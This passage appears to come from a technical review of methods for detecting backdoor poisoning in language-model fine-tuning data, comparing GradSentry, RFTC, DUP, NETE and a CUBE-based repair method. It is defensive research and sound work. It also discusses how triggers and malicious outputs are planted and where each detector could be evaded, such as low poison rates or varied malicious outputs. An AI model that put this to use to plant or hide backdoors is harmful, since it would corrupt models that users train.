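H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k

The score H, called normalized spectral entropy, is 0 when a single pattern accounts for everything and 1 when all k are equally strong. With only four singular values, two invented examples would score as follows:

| Singular values | Shares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.92 |

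Multiplying all the values by ten would not change either score, so a large gradient isn't suspicious in itself.

GradSentry flags examples with high scores. To set the threshold, it draws a smoothed histogram of the scores in the dataset, finds the peaks nearest to 0 and 1, and takes the lowest point between them. If the histogram doesn't have two clear peaks, it uses 0.7, which would flag the second example above and keep the first. Whether an example is flagged therefore usually depends on the other examples in the dataset, even though its score does not.

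Zhao and colleagues say poisoned examples score high because the model must learn two things from them, the ordinary task and the link from trigger to malicious output. Response length may be a simpler explanation. Each predicted token adds one term to G, and a sum of five such terms has at most five nonzero singular values. If the loss covers only the response, a five-token answer can score at most ln 5 / ln 16 = 0.58, whatever it contains. The malicious sentence more than doubles the number of terms, which raises the limit. Responses in the four test datasets average about five tokens, so these tests can't distinguish the two explanations. If length is the cause, clean responses of several hundred words could score as high as poisoned ones.

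On these datasets GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 main tests. Its F1 was at least 97% on three datasets but only 70% to 73% on WebQA. Zhao and colleagues' results for WebQA with BadNet show how F1 can favour a detector that misses poison. The counts are calculated from their percentages:

| Method | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Poisoned examples missed (of 340) | Clean examples discarded (of 3,061) | Accuracy after training (%) |
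|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 100 | 52.31 | 0 | 620 | 38.73 |
| GraCeFul | 88.53 | 93.92 | 39 | 0 | 39.37 |
| GradSentry | 100 | 71.50 | 0 | 271 | 39.67 |

The ASR was 0% after all three filters. The 39 poisoned examples that GraCeFul missed made up about 1.3% of the remaining data, too little to plant this backdoor, but other attacks have succeeded with about 1%. Losing the 271 clean examples that GradSentry discarded had no visible effect on accuracy, so its mistakes were safer than GraCeFul's for a user who can spare some data.

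GradSentry also did better on unpoisoned data, discarding 11% of WebQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. Its recall was 100% at every poison rate from 1% to 90%, and it worked on samples of FreebaseQA too small for CUBE or GraCeFul to run on.

GradSentry's threshold rule is less reliable than its score. When Zhao and colleagues used gradients from a middle layer instead, its F1 was 18.18%, which is what a detector gets by flagging every example at a 10% poison rate. With the best possible threshold, the same scores would have given an F1 of 95.37%. The best threshold also varies between models, from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral to about 0.80 for Vicuna, so the fallback of 0.7 doesn't suit all of them.

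Like GraCeFul, GradSentry needs the model's weights and a gradient for each example. Zhao and colleagues tested it against an adaptive attack they designed, which added harmless sentences to the prompts and varied how much of the correct answer came before the malicious sentence. GradSentry still found all the poisoned examples. However, the attack did not change the malicious sentence, which is the most likely source of the high scores. Zhao and colleagues limit their claim to this attack and leave attacks that directly minimize the score to future work. A test by an outside team would be stronger evidence.

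### RFTC compares responses with a second model's

RFTC, from Chen, Zhang and colleagues, looks for poison in what the attacker wants the model to say. It first gives each prompt to a reference model, a small model that can already do the task, and compares the reference model's response with the one in the dataset. It splits the dataset's response into sentences and calculates what share of each sentence's two-word sequences also occur in the reference response. The lowest share becomes the score of the whole example:

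score = minimum over sentences of (matching two-word sequences / all two-word sequences)

Suppose the dataset's response is "The meeting was called to order at 10.10 a.m. Get out of my way!" and the reference model writes "The meeting opened at 10.10 a.m." Three of the eight sequences in the first sentence match, or 37.5%. None of the four in the second sentence match, so the example scores 0. RFTC treats any score below 10% as suspicious. If the sentences weren't scored separately, a long correct translation could keep the score above 10% despite a short malicious sentence.

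Many clean responses also score below 10%, because a sentence often has several good translations. On the translation data, the first stage alone flagged 11% to 15% of the clean examples. RFTC therefore clusters the flagged responses by their words. It uses TF-IDF to give more weight to words that are rare in the other responses, then groups the responses with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of a set number of cluster centres. It tries up to ten clusters and stops where adding more brings little improvement.

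RFTC then keeps the loosest cluster, the one whose members lie furthest from their centre on average, and discards the others. CUBE keeps the largest cluster instead. That rule could keep the poisoned responses here, because RFTC's first stage leaves most of the clean data out of the clustering. If 200 of 1,000 examples were poisoned and the first stage flagged all of them along with 15% of the clean ones, RFTC would cluster 200 poisoned and 120 clean responses, and the largest cluster could be a poisoned one.

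RFTC doesn't check whether a prompt looks odd, so making a trigger fluent doesn't help an attacker evade it. The next table compares RFTC with GraCeFul in tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. The combination trigger is a pair of interjections, such as "well" and "oh". IWSLT and WMT are collections of translations.

| Dataset | Trigger | Different malicious sentences | Recall, GraCeFul (%) | ASR after GraCeFul (%) | Recall, RFTC (%) |
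|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT | rare word | 3 | 49.3 | 78.8 | 98.0 |
| IWSLT | combination | 3 | 34.0 | 87.4 | 98.1 |
| IWSLT | sentence structure | 1 | 97.6 | 0 | 97.6 |
| WMT | rare word | 3 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 99.7 |
| WMT | combination | 3 | 100 | 0 | 99.7 |
| WMT | sentence structure | 1 | 99.0 | 0 | 99.8 |
| CoQA | rare word | 3 | 100 | 0 | 96.1 |
| CoQA | combination | 3 | 66.7 | 42.4 | 95.9 |
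| CoQA | sentence structure | 1 | 100 | 0 | 98.2 |

RFTC reduced the ASR to 0% in every row and flagged almost no clean examples. GraCeFul flagged 2% to 4% of the clean translations and 17% to 21% of the clean CoQA examples.

This outside test of GraCeFul used ordinary attacks rather than adaptive ones. GraCeFul did well whenever there was a single malicious sentence. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute its other failures partly to an assumption that there is only one trigger. Two of its recall figures were 34.0% and 66.7%, so it may have caught one of the three malicious sentences in the first case and two in the second.

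RFTC can fail in a similar way. Its recall for rare-word triggers was 65.4% when each malicious sentence appeared in about 1% of a 10,000-example sample, and above 97% at 2% and 5%. At 1%, a group of identical sentences may be too small to form its own cluster.

RFTC assumes that the attacker's output differs from what the reference model would write and repeats its wording across poisoned examples. A backdoor that slanted answers differently each time could pass the second stage even if the first stage flagged every poisoned example. RFTC is also a poor fit for open-ended tasks. Two good essays on the same question may share few two-word sequences, so the first stage would flag most clean essays. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that judging open-ended answers remains an obstacle.

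RFTC requires a reference model but not the weights of the model the user plans to fine-tune. The reference model can be small. One with 49 million parameters flagged about as many clean translations as one with 610 million, though one with 2 million flagged twice as many. The reference model can also contain a backdoor, as long as that backdoor differs from the one in the data. On unpoisoned data, RFTC discarded 4.7% of IWSLT, almost none of WMT and 9.4% of CoQA. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did not test it against an adaptive attack, and they list designing subtler attacks to break it as future work.

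### Changes across layers and under random edits

CUBE clusters the last layer, although DAN's results showed that earlier layers can separate poison better. Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP* (2026), build on this with a detector that checks incoming texts after training. It combines two scores. The first measures how far a text's representation lies from those of clean texts, using the three layers that best separate the clean classes. The second follows the representation from layer to layer. It subtracts each layer's vector from the next, collects the differences in a matrix and computes its singular values:

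trajectory score = largest singular value / sum of all singular values

A high score means the representation keeps moving in much the same direction. The detector puts both scores on a common scale, takes a weighted average and sets a threshold that about 5% of clean texts exceed.

Across three datasets, four attacks and four models, the detector missed 6.3% of the poisoned texts on average, compared with 48.4% for DAN. But DAN did far worse here than in its original paper, where it missed less than 1% of the poisoned texts on SST-2, so part of the gap may come from differences in setup. The new detector also did poorly in some cases, missing 44% of the texts with a sentence-structure trigger when the model was BERT.

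Most of the benefit seems to come from the distance score. In 12 comparisons on SST-2, adding the trajectory score raised the AUROC by more than two points only once, for BART with a rare-word trigger, and lowered it twice.

Hu and colleagues assume access to the backdoored model and some clean examples, but not to the training data. A user could train a model on suspect data and score the training examples, but the paper does not test this. In their own adaptive test, they pulled poisoned representations towards clean ones. They report only clean accuracy and the ASR after a second stage, in which the model unlearns the backdoor. The ASR for the style trigger rose from 5.8% to 12.3%, but the paper does not report how many more texts the detector missed.

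Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, stay closer to ONION. Their detector, NETE, replaces random words instead of deleting each word in turn. A masked language model fills in about 10% of the words, several times over, and a model such as GPT-2 measures how much less probable the text becomes:

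d = ln P(original text) − average of ln P(edited texts)

NETE flags texts whose log probability drops only slightly after random edits. For example, if a clean text falls from −100 to −115 and a text with a trigger falls from −130 to −138, the drops are 15 and 8, so the second text is more suspicious. NETE uses this rule because Peng and colleagues found that random edits changed the log probability of triggered texts less than that of clean ones for word, sentence, sentence-structure and style triggers. This may be because an awkward text has less fluency to lose. If so, clean texts full of slang could also cause false alarms.

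NETE needs only off-the-shelf language models, not the poisoned model or clean examples, and a user can run it on training data or incoming texts. Peng and colleagues report that it outperforms other detectors with equally low requirements. Zhao's and Hu's teams didn't include NETE in their comparisons, so those comparisons provide no independent evidence of how well it works against ordinary or adaptive attacks.

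### CUBE as the first step of a repair method

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still uses CUBE to find candidate poisoned examples when repairing a model that already contains a backdoor. It estimates the trigger from these candidates, for example by looking for words or phrases that are unusually common among them. It then adds the estimated trigger to clean texts and trains the model to respond as if the trigger were absent.

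This use of CUBE tolerates more detection errors than filtering does. If only a third of the flagged examples were poisoned, the trigger would still be far more common among them than in the rest of the data. CUBE might also miss half of the poisoned examples without harm, as long as the other half were enough to identify the trigger. The method fails if CUBE finds so few poisoned examples that the estimated trigger is wrong.

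The paper does not measure CUBE's precision, recall or F1, and it does not test the repair with the true poisoned examples, so its results describe CUBE and the repair together. In the original benchmark, CUBE had left the ASR at 100% with BERT, BadNet and HSOL. With the same combination in this paper, only 5.5% of non-target texts with the trigger still received the target label after repair. CUBE may have worked properly this time, or it may have caught just enough poison to reveal the trigger.

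The causes of the failures are just as hard to identify. With Mistral on AG News, 69% of texts containing a sentence-structure trigger still received the target label after the repair, and either CUBE's candidates or the repair itself could be the cause. The method needs the poisoned model's weights, the suspect training data and clean examples. The paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work.
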